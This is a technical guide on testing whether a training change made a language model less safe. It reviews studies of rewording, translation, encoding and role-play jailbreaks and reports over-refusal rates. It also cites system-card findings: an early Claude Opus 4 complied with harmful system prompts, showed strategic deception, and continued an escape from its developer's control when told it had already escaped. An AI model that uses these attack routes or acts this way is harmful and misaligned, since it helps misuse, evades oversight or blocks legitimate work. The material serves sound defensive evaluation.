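A model that complies with more reworded requests may have lost some of its safety training, or it may have become more erratic. Testing only harmful prompts can't show which happened, because an erratic model will also comply with some requests it used to refuse. Adding harmless prompts can help, since an erratic model should also start refusing some of those.

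Zhou and colleagues ran this control with 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that a model might wrongly refuse, and changed their form in the same ways. They counted new over-refusals, meaning prompts that the model answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other form. The rate was 6% for both GPT models, 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18% for DeepSeek-V3. On the last two models, rewording caused over-refusals at a higher rate than new unsafe responses. The simplest interpretation is that refusal in these models depends partly on wording, so rewording can turn a refusal into an answer or an answer into a refusal.

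However, the two pools of prompts differed in topic, and XSTest prompts resemble harmful requests by design, so the XSTest prompts may lie unusually close to that line. The control therefore shows that instability exists in both directions, but not that it is equally strong in both. A matched control would pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, in a similar sentence, and reword both in the same way. Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets are a useful model for writing the pairs.

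To assess a training change, the tester should compare the rates of unsafe compliance and over-refusal before and after it. If unsafe compliance rises while over-refusal stays level or falls, the model has become more willing to answer in general, which indicates a loss of safety. If both rise, the change has probably made refusal less consistent. This is still a defect, since erratic harmful answers are no less harmful, but extra refusal training would be a poor fix because it could raise over-refusal further.

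### When rewording changes the request

All of this assumes that the reworded prompt still asks for the same thing. Zhou and colleagues had Claude compare each reworded request with its original. Claude judged that 91.9% of the paraphrases, 93.8% of the Chinese translations and 94.1% of the mixed forms kept the original intent, but only 82.4% of the indirect framings did. Some of the indirect framings had softened a request for harmful help into an abstract question, which a model can answer safely.

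This is intent drift, and it can make a general failure look input-specific. If the changed model complies with R but gives a harmless answer to a softened version, the tester may wrongly conclude that rewording removed the failure. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro hint at this kind of drift. It refused the indirect framings less often than the originals (61.6% against 71.4%) but also gave harmful help less often (7.3% against 14.9%), so the share of responses that neither refused nor gave harmful help rose from about 14% to 31%.

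The Chinese and mixed forms had equally large shares of such responses, although few requests in those forms had lost their intent, so drift is not the only possible cause. The 256-token limit may have cut off some answers before they reached anything harmful.

DeepSeek-V3's results show how to check whether drift is large enough to explain a drop in unsafe compliance. The model's rate fell from 18.9% on the original requests to 6.8% on the indirect framings, 17.6% of which had lost the original intent. If none of those had drawn a harmful answer and the rest had failed at the original rate, unsafe compliance would have been 0.824 × 18.9%, or 15.6%. Drift could explain the whole drop only if it had occurred mostly in requests that DeepSeek-V3 was willing to answer. More likely, the indirect framing also made the model more cautious.

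The new failures also persisted when Zhou and colleagues excluded rewordings that had lost the original intent. The share of requests that failed in at least one form fell only from 27.8% to 25.9% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not change on GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek-V3. But the same model judged both intent and safety, so any blind spot in it could affect both judgments.

Drift harms a comparison between two models less than a comparison between two forms. Both models answer the same softened question, so if both answer it safely, the prompt drops out of the McNemar test and the tester has only wasted a variation. The comparison between forms, which decides whether a failure is input-specific, has no such safeguard. With 30 rewordings of R, a person can read them all before testing either model and discard any that change the request.

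### Clusters of harmless paraphrases

Testers who want a ready-made harmless control can use ParaGuard, which Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built to find contradictory refusals (*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*). They took 2,000 prompts from three benchmarks of harmless requests that models tend to refuse and generated five paraphrases of each, for example by changing the formality or softening a keyword. Automatic filters removed paraphrases that differed too much from the original in meaning or too little in spelling. Another filter kept only prompts with middling risk scores, which looked neither obviously innocent nor obviously harmful. About 10,000 prompts remained, grouped by intent.

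The meaning filter is rather loose. It requires a similarity of at least 0.60 between numerical representations of the two sentences, and a sentence and its negation can easily score higher.

On this collection, Mistral 7B refused 4.65% of prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 4.66%. To find out whether equal rates hid different degrees of consistency, Anonto and colleagues compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. Each pair received a confusion score, a weighted sum of three differences:

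- how far apart the model's representations of the two prompts' tokens are (weight 0.4)
- how differently the model predicts those tokens (0.1)
- how much the two prompts differ in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model (0.5)

A refused prompt's Confusion Index is the average of the five scores. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index across refused prompts. The Confusion Rate was 40.9% for Mistral 7B and 0.4% for Qwen 3 8B. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen's refusals are far more consistent.

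That conclusion is doubtful, because the score rises with the difference between the two prompts. Two identical prompts would score zero, so if a model accepted one prompt and refused a near-copy, the score would be close to its minimum despite the clear inconsistency. A low Confusion Rate may therefore mean that a model's refused prompts closely resemble ones it accepted. The procedure also searches all accepted prompts for neighbours, not just those in the same cluster, so some pairs may not share an intent. It also recognises refusals by phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", so it misses refusals phrased any other way.

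The clusters are more useful than the scores because a tester can run both models on all of them and count the mixed clusters, in which a model refuses some phrasings and answers others. In the equivalent measurement by Zhou and colleagues, the refusal decision differed between forms for 15–18% of their harmful requests on the GPT models and 38.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a training change increases the number of mixed clusters, refusal has come to depend more on wording, even if the overall refusal rate is unchanged.

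### A published prompt and 200 variants

If R comes from a public benchmark, its wording may be familiar to the model, so rewording it changes the phrasing and also removes that familiarity. The best-studied example is a scenario published in November 2023, in which the model acts as a trading agent for a struggling company and receives an illegal tip about a merger, and the safe response is not to trade on the tip.

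Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, compared the published text with variants that altered names, formatting or phrasing. They used 36 formulations and ran each 300 times on seven models at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade. Llama 3.3 70B made it in 43% of runs when the fictional company was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. Results varied much less across six batches of 300 runs of the published version, so chance cannot explain a gap of that size. All four models that ever broke the law did so more often with the published version than with the variants on average.

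In January 2026, Aithos, the foundation behind that test, followed it up with 200 variants, described in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*. Fifty were much shorter than the published text, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. Each model answered each variant 100 times. Claude Sonnet 4 again refused every time. Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in over 85% of runs on the published text but almost never on the much shorter variants. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs on the published text, rarely on the much longer variants and almost never on the much shorter ones.

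Aithos suggests that the published scenario had entered these models' training data and created a narrow blind spot. The results only partly fit this explanation. Variants of about the same length as the original drew similar violation rates from Qwen 3, so the exact wording cannot be the cause. Claude Haiku 3 also did worst near the published version, although its training data ends before the scenario appeared. Aithos acknowledges this and proposes that the text happens to combine a length, structure and framing that elicit the behaviour, and that exposure in training may add to the effect in newer models.

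Two simpler explanations are possible. Researchers tend to publish scenarios that produce a failure, and GPT-4 often made the illegal trade in this one, so most rewordings would probably produce it less often, as with rewordings of a newly failing prompt. The much shorter variants may also have dropped details that matter. The original study found that pressure on the agent and the chance of getting caught affect how often a model breaks the law, and a shorter text has less room to describe either. Aithos states that all 200 variants describe the same prohibited activity, but a variant that puts less pressure on the model is an easier test.

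To separate these explanations for R, the tester needs rewordings of about the same length that keep every detail of the situation, and some unpublished requests for the same kind of help. If R fails while close rewordings are safe, the exact text is probably responsible. If the close rewordings fail too and only the short ones are safe, the cause is more likely a detail of the situation that the short versions leave out.

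## Translation and encoding: lost safety or lost understanding

Translating or encoding R replaces its text completely, so it tests whether refusal depends on English or on what the request means. But the model may be unable to read the new version, which is rarely a problem with paraphrases. If the changed model complies with R in English but gives no harmful help in Welsh, the failure may be specific to English, or the model may not have understood the Welsh.

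### Why refusal may not carry over

Most safety work uses English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers on other languages. About 90% of the datasets it covered included at least one of the languages with the most digital text, and under 8% included any language with almost none. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have little text for models to learn from, could get past GPT-4's refusals. Later benchmarks showed similar weaknesses in other models.

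In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on how a model represents text. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the same requests in several languages and compared its internal representations layer by layer. The representations clustered by language in the early and late layers but by meaning in the middle layers, where an English request lay closer to its Swahili version than to other English requests. Much of the model's understanding is therefore common to all the languages it reads. On this account, safety training uses text in a few languages and ties refusal partly to those languages instead of fully to the shared meaning.

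To test this, Yang and colleagues trained models to refuse using examples in English, Chinese and Korean only, with six standard training methods. Afterwards, Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful responses to at most 2% of English test requests but to between 44% and 57% of Swahili ones, compared with 56% in Swahili before the training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Swahili rate fell from 46% to between 19% and 38%, so some of the training carried over. The researchers then added a small classifier that detects signs of harm in the middle layer, and trained the models to use its signal. With the same three training languages, the Swahili rate fell to 13% for Qwen and 8% for Llama. This suggests that the models could already represent the harm in Swahili and that ordinary safety training had not used that representation.

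The classifier worked better in Swahili on Qwen models that scored higher on a Swahili general knowledge test, although the gains levelled off. Refusal can only carry over to a language the model understands reasonably well.

A repair to the changed model may have the same limits as the original safety training. If the developer adds English refusals after R fails, R may still fail in Swahili, so the retest should include translations.

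### A model with separate terms for prompt and language

A model's raw failure rate in Swahili could reflect a weakness across the whole language or on only a few requests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separates these two cases with item response theory, a method from educational testing in which a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the language model is the pupil, a harmful request is the question, and a safe response is a correct answer.

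Their prompts came from MultiJail, a set of 315 requests, each in ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at several sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, which produced about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 labeled the responses safe or unsafe. On a sample of 300, its labels matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and another's 97%.

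The probability that model j responds safely to request i in language L is

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%. The first pair of round brackets describes the model, and the second describes the difficulty of the prompt:

- θ (theta) is the model's general safety, measured in English.
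- δ (delta) is how much safer or less safe that model is in language L than in English.
- β (beta) is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ (gamma) is the extra difficulty that language L adds to every request, for every model.
- τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this particular language, after the other terms have accounted for what they can.
- α (alpha) is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

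For English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

The data alone cannot separate γ from τ, because raising γ by 1 for Swahili and lowering every Swahili τ by 1 would leave the predictions unchanged. Zhang, Patel and colleagues therefore chose the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption, the horseshoe prior, that pulls the remaining τ values towards zero unless the data strongly support a larger value.

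This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms differ for a tester. Suppose the earlier and the changed model both have θ = 3, every request has β = 1 and α = 1, and both models respond safely to each request in English 88% of the time. The table shows the chance of a safe response in Swahili under three causes of weakness.

| Cause | Earlier model, R | Earlier model, other requests | Changed model, R | Changed model, other requests |
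|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili is harder for every model (γ = 1) | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| R is an odd case in Swahili (τ = 2) | 50% | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| The changed model is weaker in Swahili (δ = −1) | 88% | 88% | 73% | 73% |

Only the last row points to the training change. A tester who ran only R in Swahili, and only on the changed model, would see a drop in every row.

The equation has no term for a weakness that one model has on one request in one language, because τ is the same for all models. Yet a training change could produce such a weakness. For instance, R might fail in Swahili only on the changed model, while other Swahili requests remain safe. This result would count as noise in the statistical model. Fitting the statistical model also takes many models, and the tester has only two. But the tester can make a similar comparison by translating about 30 other harmful requests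 along with R and running both models on all of them. If the changed model does worse than the original on most of the Swahili requests, the loss applies to Swahili generally, whereas if it does worse only on R, the loss is specific to R in Swahili.

### Results by language

The results contradict the rule that safety falls as a language becomes rarer. English was the least safe language overall, and it was the worst language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Different sampling settings of the same model are not independent tests, but counting only one setting per model gave a similar share, 6 of 16. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. GPT models, however, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier work would predict. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, translation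 into Chinese mostly made no difference or lowered unsafe compliance.

Grok's better results in Bengali could mean it didn't understand the requests. To check, Zhang, Patel and colleagues had another model look for responses that showed a lack of understanding, such as asking for a translation. It found them in 4% of Grok's Javanese responses and in under 2% of its Swahili and Bengali ones. After they removed these responses, Grok's failure rate in English was still 6 to 10 points higher than in the three low-resource languages.

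This check could overstate how much a model understands because, under its instructions, any refusal of a harmful request counted as understanding. A model would pass if it refused after recognising only one alarming word in a Bengali sentence, or if it refused most Bengali requests of any kind. Ruling this out would require testing harmless Bengali requests too.

The values of τ show that many weaknesses are specific to a request. Outside the 40 stable requests, 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English by more than the language's general offset, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. Including τ also improved predictions. Given one safe and one unsafe result chosen at random, the full model gave the safe one a higher probability of safety 94% of the time, compared with 89% without τ.

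However, individual τ values need to be interpreted with caution. When Zhang, Patel and colleagues used another language as the reference instead of English, on average only 38% of the entries that appeared in either of two lists of the 100 largest values appeared in both. A large τ is therefore a reason to inspect a prompt, but it isn't enough to support a conclusion about that prompt.

Low-resource languages also had more prompts that drew safe responses on some runs and unsafe ones on others. R will probably need more repeated runs in Swahili than in English.

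### How translations fail

Bad translation explains only about 1% of the variation in large τ values. Native speakers rated the quality of all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts, and their ratings had almost no correlation with τ. They rated 40 prompts as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable faults in another 66, even though people had translated all the prompts by hand.

The correlation can be weak even if bad translations had a serious effect in a few cases, because most translations were good. Among the 50 largest τ values in these three languages, six belonged to severely mistranslated prompts, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up. The pair had one of the highest τ values in the study, and only 43% of its responses were graded safe. But explaining how to warm up a car isn't unsafe, so some of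 these "failures" are probably grading errors caused by the translation.

Good translations can also change how a request comes across. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with large τ values and judged that 12 involved a cultural mismatch, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers. There was no comparison group of prompts with ordinary τ values, so it isn't clear whether 12 is unusually many.

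Automatic translation adds its own faults. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, used GPT-5-mini to translate seven English test sets into 11 languages. They kept repair records for two of the sets, in which 978 of 6,820 translations (14%) failed basic checks. In a pilot, the faults included refusals, broken formatting and missing parts of conversations. GPT-4o retranslated the failures from the English and fixed 392, and further rounds of repair left four. If they had dropped the failures instead, the remaining prompts might have been milder than the originals, because a translator is more likely to refuse the most harmful ones.

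Al Sahili and colleagues found that 274 prompts, or 1.2% of those they audited, had passed the basic checks but were still in English. These prompts would make the model's behaviour in the target language look more like its behaviour in English than it is.

Al Sahili and colleagues also tested whether translation had made harmful requests harmless. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, labelled each version of a prompt separately. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% harmless in translation. This figure is almost certainly too high, because Gemma's labels matched the original ones on only 88.7% of the English prompts. When given each translation alongside its source, Gemma rated 99.6% as keeping the meaning, which is probably too high. The researchers have planned a check by bilingual people but have no results yet. For one seed prompt in a few languages, bilingual readers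 can check directly whether the request is still harmful.

Two small models then answered the translated prompts and had nearly opposite problems. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of a set of unsafe requests in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen 2.5 7B refused unsafe requests about as often in most languages as in English, but its refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

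Harmful help rose less than refusals fell. On another set of requests, Llama's average harmfulness score rose from 1.5 out of 100 in English to 8.0 in Turkish. The true rise may be larger, because every response had the same length limit in tokens. Many languages need more tokens than English for the same content, so the limit cut off more of the non-English answers. The tester should set a generous limit and check how often responses reach it in each language.

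### Translating a test or adapting it

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives advice on testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Most of the advice applies more widely. The document recommends working with native speakers who know the subject to adapt tests to local laws, institutions and threats, instead of only translating them. It also recommends validating automatic judges separately in each language and reporting results by language instead of as one overall score. In joint testing led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, automatic judges differed most from human experts in Japanese and Telugu.

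The Forum also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product. A product may include filters that screen requests and responses, so a failure in Swahili could come from a filter trained on English, even if the model behaves the same way in both languages. The tester can locate the cause by running R with and without the filters.

A close translation is better than an adaptation for testing whether R's failure extends from English to Swahili, because the two prompts should ask for the same thing. If the question is whether the training change weakened safety in Swahili, both models receive the same Swahili prompt. That prompt needn't match an English original, so a request that a Swahili speaker would actually write is the better test.

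### Encodings, and the harmless prompts that tests leave out

*SORRY-Bench* applies 20 variations to 440 harmful requests in 44 categories of harm. The variations are six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, five translations and four encodings, which use character codes and simple ciphers. The benchmark adds instructions and examples to the encoded requests to explain the notation, and it decodes the response before a judge sees it.

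The benchmark's results date from 2024 and concern models that developers have since replaced. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B complied with 34.7% of the requests in Tamil and 29.5% in Malayalam, but with only 15.6% in French and 16.9% in simplified Chinese. The French and Chinese rates were close to the rate for the original English. Three persuasion techniques produced more compliance than any of these languages, at 45–59%.

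*PsychoSafe* also fine-tuned models to refuse. After that training, a judge recorded compliance in only 9 of 22,971 results for the variations. On inspection, all nine were partial translations or text stuck in a loop, so a positive label can be weak evidence of a safety failure. But a model that refused every request in an unusual form, harmful or not, would also have an almost perfect refusal rate.

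Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested for this by replacing ordinary letters with look-alike characters in 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. The harm gap is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones has a gap of 100 points, and one that ignores the content has a gap of zero.

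| Model | Plain text: harmful refused | Plain text: harmless refused | Harm gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

The four models look almost equally safe on encoded harmful requests, but they behave very differently on harmless ones. Llama refused nearly everything, while Qwen still answered most harmless requests. Mistral refused far more harmful requests in encoded form than in plain text, but its refusals of harmless ones rose even more.

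In a separate test, the models could decode between 88% and 98% of the look-alike text, so lost understanding does not explain these refusals. The surrounding instructions, which announce an encoding, were part of the cause. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues put harmless requests in plain text inside those instructions, Llama refused 83% of them and Qwen refused 12%. Llama was therefore reacting mostly to the instructions, while Qwen was reacting mostly to the characters. A tester who encodes R should also run R in plain text with the same instructions around it.

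Results vary too much between encodings for one to represent the whole family. With a second encoding, which used stylised letters, Llama's harm gap was 18 points instead of zero. Mistral couldn't decode this text at all and refused every request, harmful or harmless, so a test with only harmful prompts would have given it a perfect safety score.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested the versions of Tülu 3 that its developers released from three successive stages of training. The last version was much better than the first at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99 to 94 out of 100, while refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 79 to 48, so the harm gap rose from 20 to 46 points. Five harmful requests changed from refusal to non-refusal and none changed the other way, which gives a p-value of 0.06. On its own, this change looks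 like a slight loss of safety.

The five changed requests may still include real failures. The study measured refusal rather than harmful help because its jailbreak judge wrongly flagged 61–70% of the answers to harmless plain-text requests. The refusal judge also made mistakes: if a response merely repeated the encoded text, it counted as a refusal. The tester has to read the five responses to know whether the training change made the model less safe.

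### The comprehension control

The comprehension control gives the model harmless tasks in the same language or notation as the translated or encoded R. If R is in Welsh, the model might translate a Welsh paragraph about jam-making into English, or answer a question that depends on the paragraph's details. The tasks should resemble R in length and vocabulary and have the same surrounding instructions. The model can pass or fail a single task by luck, so the tester needs perhaps 20 or 30.

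A model's success in decoding harmless text doesn't quite prove that it can decode harmful text. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) found that models decoded harmful instructions less accurately than harmless text in the same simple ciphers. For GPT-4o, the share of exact decodings was 6 percentage points lower. The paper interprets this as an early form of refusal. That is plausible, because a model that declines to decode something will get the same score as one that can't. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found almost no such difference, with decoding rates for harmful and harmless requests within 2 points in 15 of 16 comparisons.

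The tester can then combine the control with the response to R:

| | The model gives the harmful help | The model does not |
|---|---|---|
| It can do the harmless tasks | The failure extends to this language or notation. | Refusal may have worked, if the model also answers ordinary harmless requests in this form. |
| It cannot do the harmless tasks | The control was probably too hard, or the label is wrong. | The result says nothing about safety. |

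If the model understands the notation and complies, the tester has found a real failure and can use the earlier model's result to determine whether the training change caused it. If the model understands but doesn't comply, the tester still has to rule out a blanket refusal like Llama's. This requires ordinary requests in the same form, such as the Welsh question about jam, as well as decoding tasks, because Llama could decode the text and still refused to act on it.

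If a model fails the control but still gives harmful help, the results conflict and are worth investigating. The model may have understood enough of R to answer it, for example if the Welsh contained a few English technical terms, or the judge may have scored fluent nonsense as help. A response that does contain the harmful help counts as unsafe compliance, regardless of the control result.

If a model can't read the prompt, the tester should not count a refusal, an off-topic answer or an empty response as safe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* similarly reports missing answers separately and does not count them as successful refusals.

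Comprehension is often partial, which can lower the measured failure rate. Suppose the changed model fails on 20% of harmful requests in English and 12% in Welsh, and completes 60% of the harmless Welsh tasks. If it also understands 60% of the harmful Welsh requests, and never gives harmful help when it doesn't understand, its failure rate on the requests it understands is 12/60, or 20%, the same as in English. The lower overall rate in Welsh would then come entirely from lost understanding.

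Both models need the comprehension control, because a training change can weaken a model's grasp of a language as well as its refusals, and some fine-tuned models become incoherent even in English. Suppose both models fail on 9% of harmful Welsh requests, but the earlier model understands 90% of those requests and the changed one only 45%. A paired comparison may show no difference. But if every failure is on a request the model understood, the earlier model fails on 10% of the requests it understands and the changed one on 20%. The changed model would give Welsh speakers no more harmful help than before, but it would give more if a later update improved its Welsh without repairing its refusals.

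## Role-play: the training data missing from an early Claude Opus 4

Rewording and translation change the text of R. Role-play can leave every word of R as it was and change only what surrounds it.

A developer who builds a product on a language model usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A system prompt may assign a role, such as "You are the assistant in a shop that sells preserving jars", set a tone, or rule out certain subjects. A role can also appear in the user's message, as in the earlier example of a scene where a cook explains jam-making.

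A role can change the context of a request, because developers train models to follow the system prompt as instructions from whoever runs the product. It can also change the request's apparent purpose, so that a question about jam seems to be research for a novel. If the request is harmful, both effects can make the model less likely to refuse.

### What Anthropic found before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a failure of this kind in early versions of Opus 4, which often complied when a system prompt asked for harmful behaviour. In simulated settings, they helped with requests about illegal drugs, stolen identities, explosives, account hacking and attacks on infrastructure. The failure "consistently required custom system prompts", and Anthropic describes one example as overriding the model's normal strong aversion to harmful uses.

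While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally omitted the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the only cause, and it made several types of change to its fine-tuning methods to fix the problem. The card does not report the effect of each change, so how much the missing data contributed is unknown. Measuring that would require comparing two training runs that differed only in that dataset.

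The card compares the early versions with the final model mostly in words:

| Test | Early versions | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | No figure published | 98.43% harmless responses |
| System prompts asking for harmful behaviour | Often complied; no rate published | Very rarely complied; no rate published |
| System prompt for a medical advice app that sells sham products | Complied "in almost every case" | Back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models; no rate published |
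| Outside tests of deception and sabotage | More strategic deception than in any model the testers had studied | Not repeated |

The most important missing figure is the one for plain requests to the early versions. The final model's 98.43% is close to the 98.96% of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it doesn't measure the versions that had the fault. The card's wording suggests that those versions still refused most plain requests, but they had other weaknesses. One was seriously vulnerable to prefilling, in which a developer writes the start of the model's response and the model continues it. Another sometimes gave too much detail on child-related requests before the user's purpose was clear. The failure therefore probably occurred mainly with harmful system prompts, but the published evidence doesn't show that it occurred only with them.

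Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, ran the outside tests and advised against deploying the early version it examined. Most of Apollo's system prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none resembled an ordinary product's instructions. Anthropic attributes the results largely, but not entirely, to the model's deference to harmful system prompts. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, Anthropic believes the final model behaves roughly like other released models in such situations.

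In those audits, Claude-based agents held 414 conversations with a model and could write system prompts for it. The company trained the problem away using a few prompts derived from the audits, which could make the repaired model look better on the audits than it is elsewhere. The company thought a significant effect was unlikely and added new audit instructions as a precaution. A tester checking a repair should likewise use roles that the developer did not train on.

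The repair also left a related behaviour mostly in place. If a system prompt tells the final model that it has already escaped from the company's control, the model generally continues the escape. Anthropic regards this as another form of excessive deference and says it added training against the behaviour only very late.

### Controls for the role

The early versions failed on many topics, but mostly under harmful system prompts. A tester who started with a plain request would probably have seen a refusal and found nothing to investigate. If the tester had instead started with a failure under a harmful system prompt and varied only the user's message, the failure might have persisted in every wording and on every topic. It would then have looked general, because the tester never changed the system prompt.

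The case suggests a set of controls, though the design is an inference and the company does not describe it. The tester runs R without a role, with a harmless role, with the harmful role that first produced the failure, and with several other harmful roles that have little in common. The table gives invented failure rates for the changed model under four possible faults, with the earlier model failing 3% of the time in every context.

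| Context | Fault tied to one role | Fault tied to harmful roles | Fault tied to any added role | General fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3% | 3% | 3% | 60% |
| Harmless role | 3% | 3% | 60% | 60% |
| Original harmful role | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Other harmful roles | 3% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Anthropic's description best fits the second fault. The tester needs the other harmful roles to distinguish it from the first fault, and the harmless role to distinguish it from the third. The tester also has to run the whole set on requests about several topics, because R alone can't show that the failure is broad. Testing thirty topics under one role wouldn't show whether other roles also cause the failure.

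As with encodings, both models also need harmless requests in every role, in case a role makes them refuse everything.

The no-role condition needs a precise definition, because many products have a system prompt that includes safety instructions. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that putting the refusal policy in the system prompt greatly reduced harmful answers. If a tester replaces such a prompt with a role, the model also loses the policy, and that loss may cause the failure. The safest course is to keep the product's usual system prompt in every condition and add any role to it. If the test has to replace the usual prompt, the harmless role should replace it too.

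Anthropic ran a similar comparison after a different accident with its data. About 150,000 published transcripts from research on a deceptive AI had entered Opus 4's pretraining data without the system prompts that explained their fictional setting. An early version sometimes treated details from the fiction as facts, mostly when a prompt used the transcripts' distinctive format or raised animal welfare. Anthropic then tested later versions in both that format and its ordinary one, and on several measures the models behaved no worse with the transcripts' format. Those versions already included a fix, so the result shows how little of the effect remained but can't show how far it had originally spread.

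### xAI's separate figures

Published figures for different contexts are rare, but several of xAI's cards include them. The Grok 4 card describes thousands of harmful requests in six languages. xAI tested them in plain form, with adversarial text in the user's message, and with adversarial text in the system message. The adversarial text doesn't have to be a role, so these tests only partly match the design above. xAI skipped the last test for the web version of Grok 4 because its users can't set a system prompt.

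xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) report the same three settings. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Plain request | Adversarial text in the user's message | Adversarial text in the system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, version for developers | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 7% | 2% | 2% |
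| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The company rounds to whole percentages, so a score of 0% on 3,000 prompts could still include up to 14 failures.

xAI's reported figures for plain requests are much worse for Grok 4.1 than for Grok 4, but they can't be used to tell whether the model changed, because they cover different languages. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier model cards had mistakenly covered only the English prompts, whereas the new figures cover all six languages. The earlier cards include the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published between the two, which also gives 0% for plain requests.

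Grok 4.1 also answered plain requests more often (7%) than requests with adversarial text (2%). The adversarial text may have made the attack easier for the model to detect. Or the two figures may count different things, since according to the card the adversarial test measures whether the model answers requests "it previously would have refused". If the test left out requests that had already failed in plain form, the 2% would be new failures on top of the 7%. To compare contexts fairly, the tester has to run the same requests in all of them and report every failure.

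The Grok 4.20 card also includes an automated audit, in which an auditing tool builds scenarios that pressure the model. In the agentic scenarios, where the model acts through tools instead of only chatting, the rate at which it cooperated with misuse fell from 24% for Grok 4.1 to 18% for Grok 4.20. When the audit also overrode the system prompt, the rate rose from 20% to 32%.

To find out how much a training change altered the effect of a context, the tester can subtract one difference from another:

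(changed model with override − changed model without) − (earlier model with override − earlier model without)

In this case it is (32 − 18) − (20 − 24), or 18 percentage points. A test without the override would have shown an improvement and missed the loss of safety that appears with it. xAI attributes the loss to Grok 4.20 following system prompts better. If that is right, a gain in a useful ability made the model less safe in one context. The card doesn't give the number of scenarios, so readers can't calculate how likely such a difference is to occur by chance.

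The same model scored 0% on harmful requests with adversarial text in the system message. That test used single-exchange templates, whereas the audit used detailed scenarios built around the model. A model that withstands one set of system-message attacks may therefore still fail in a longer task.

The company's later cards, under the name SpaceXAI, no longer give a separate figure for attacks in the system message. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports that the model complied with 0.73% of harmful requests under attack, combining attacks in the user's message and in the system message. If a tenth of the attacks were in the system message, the combined figure could be 0.73% because 7.3% of those succeeded and all the others failed.

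SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports its results by test suite instead. Compliance under standard attacks fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04% for Grok 4.6. On StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Neither result would show a loss of safety confined to system prompts.

### When fiction makes a request legitimate

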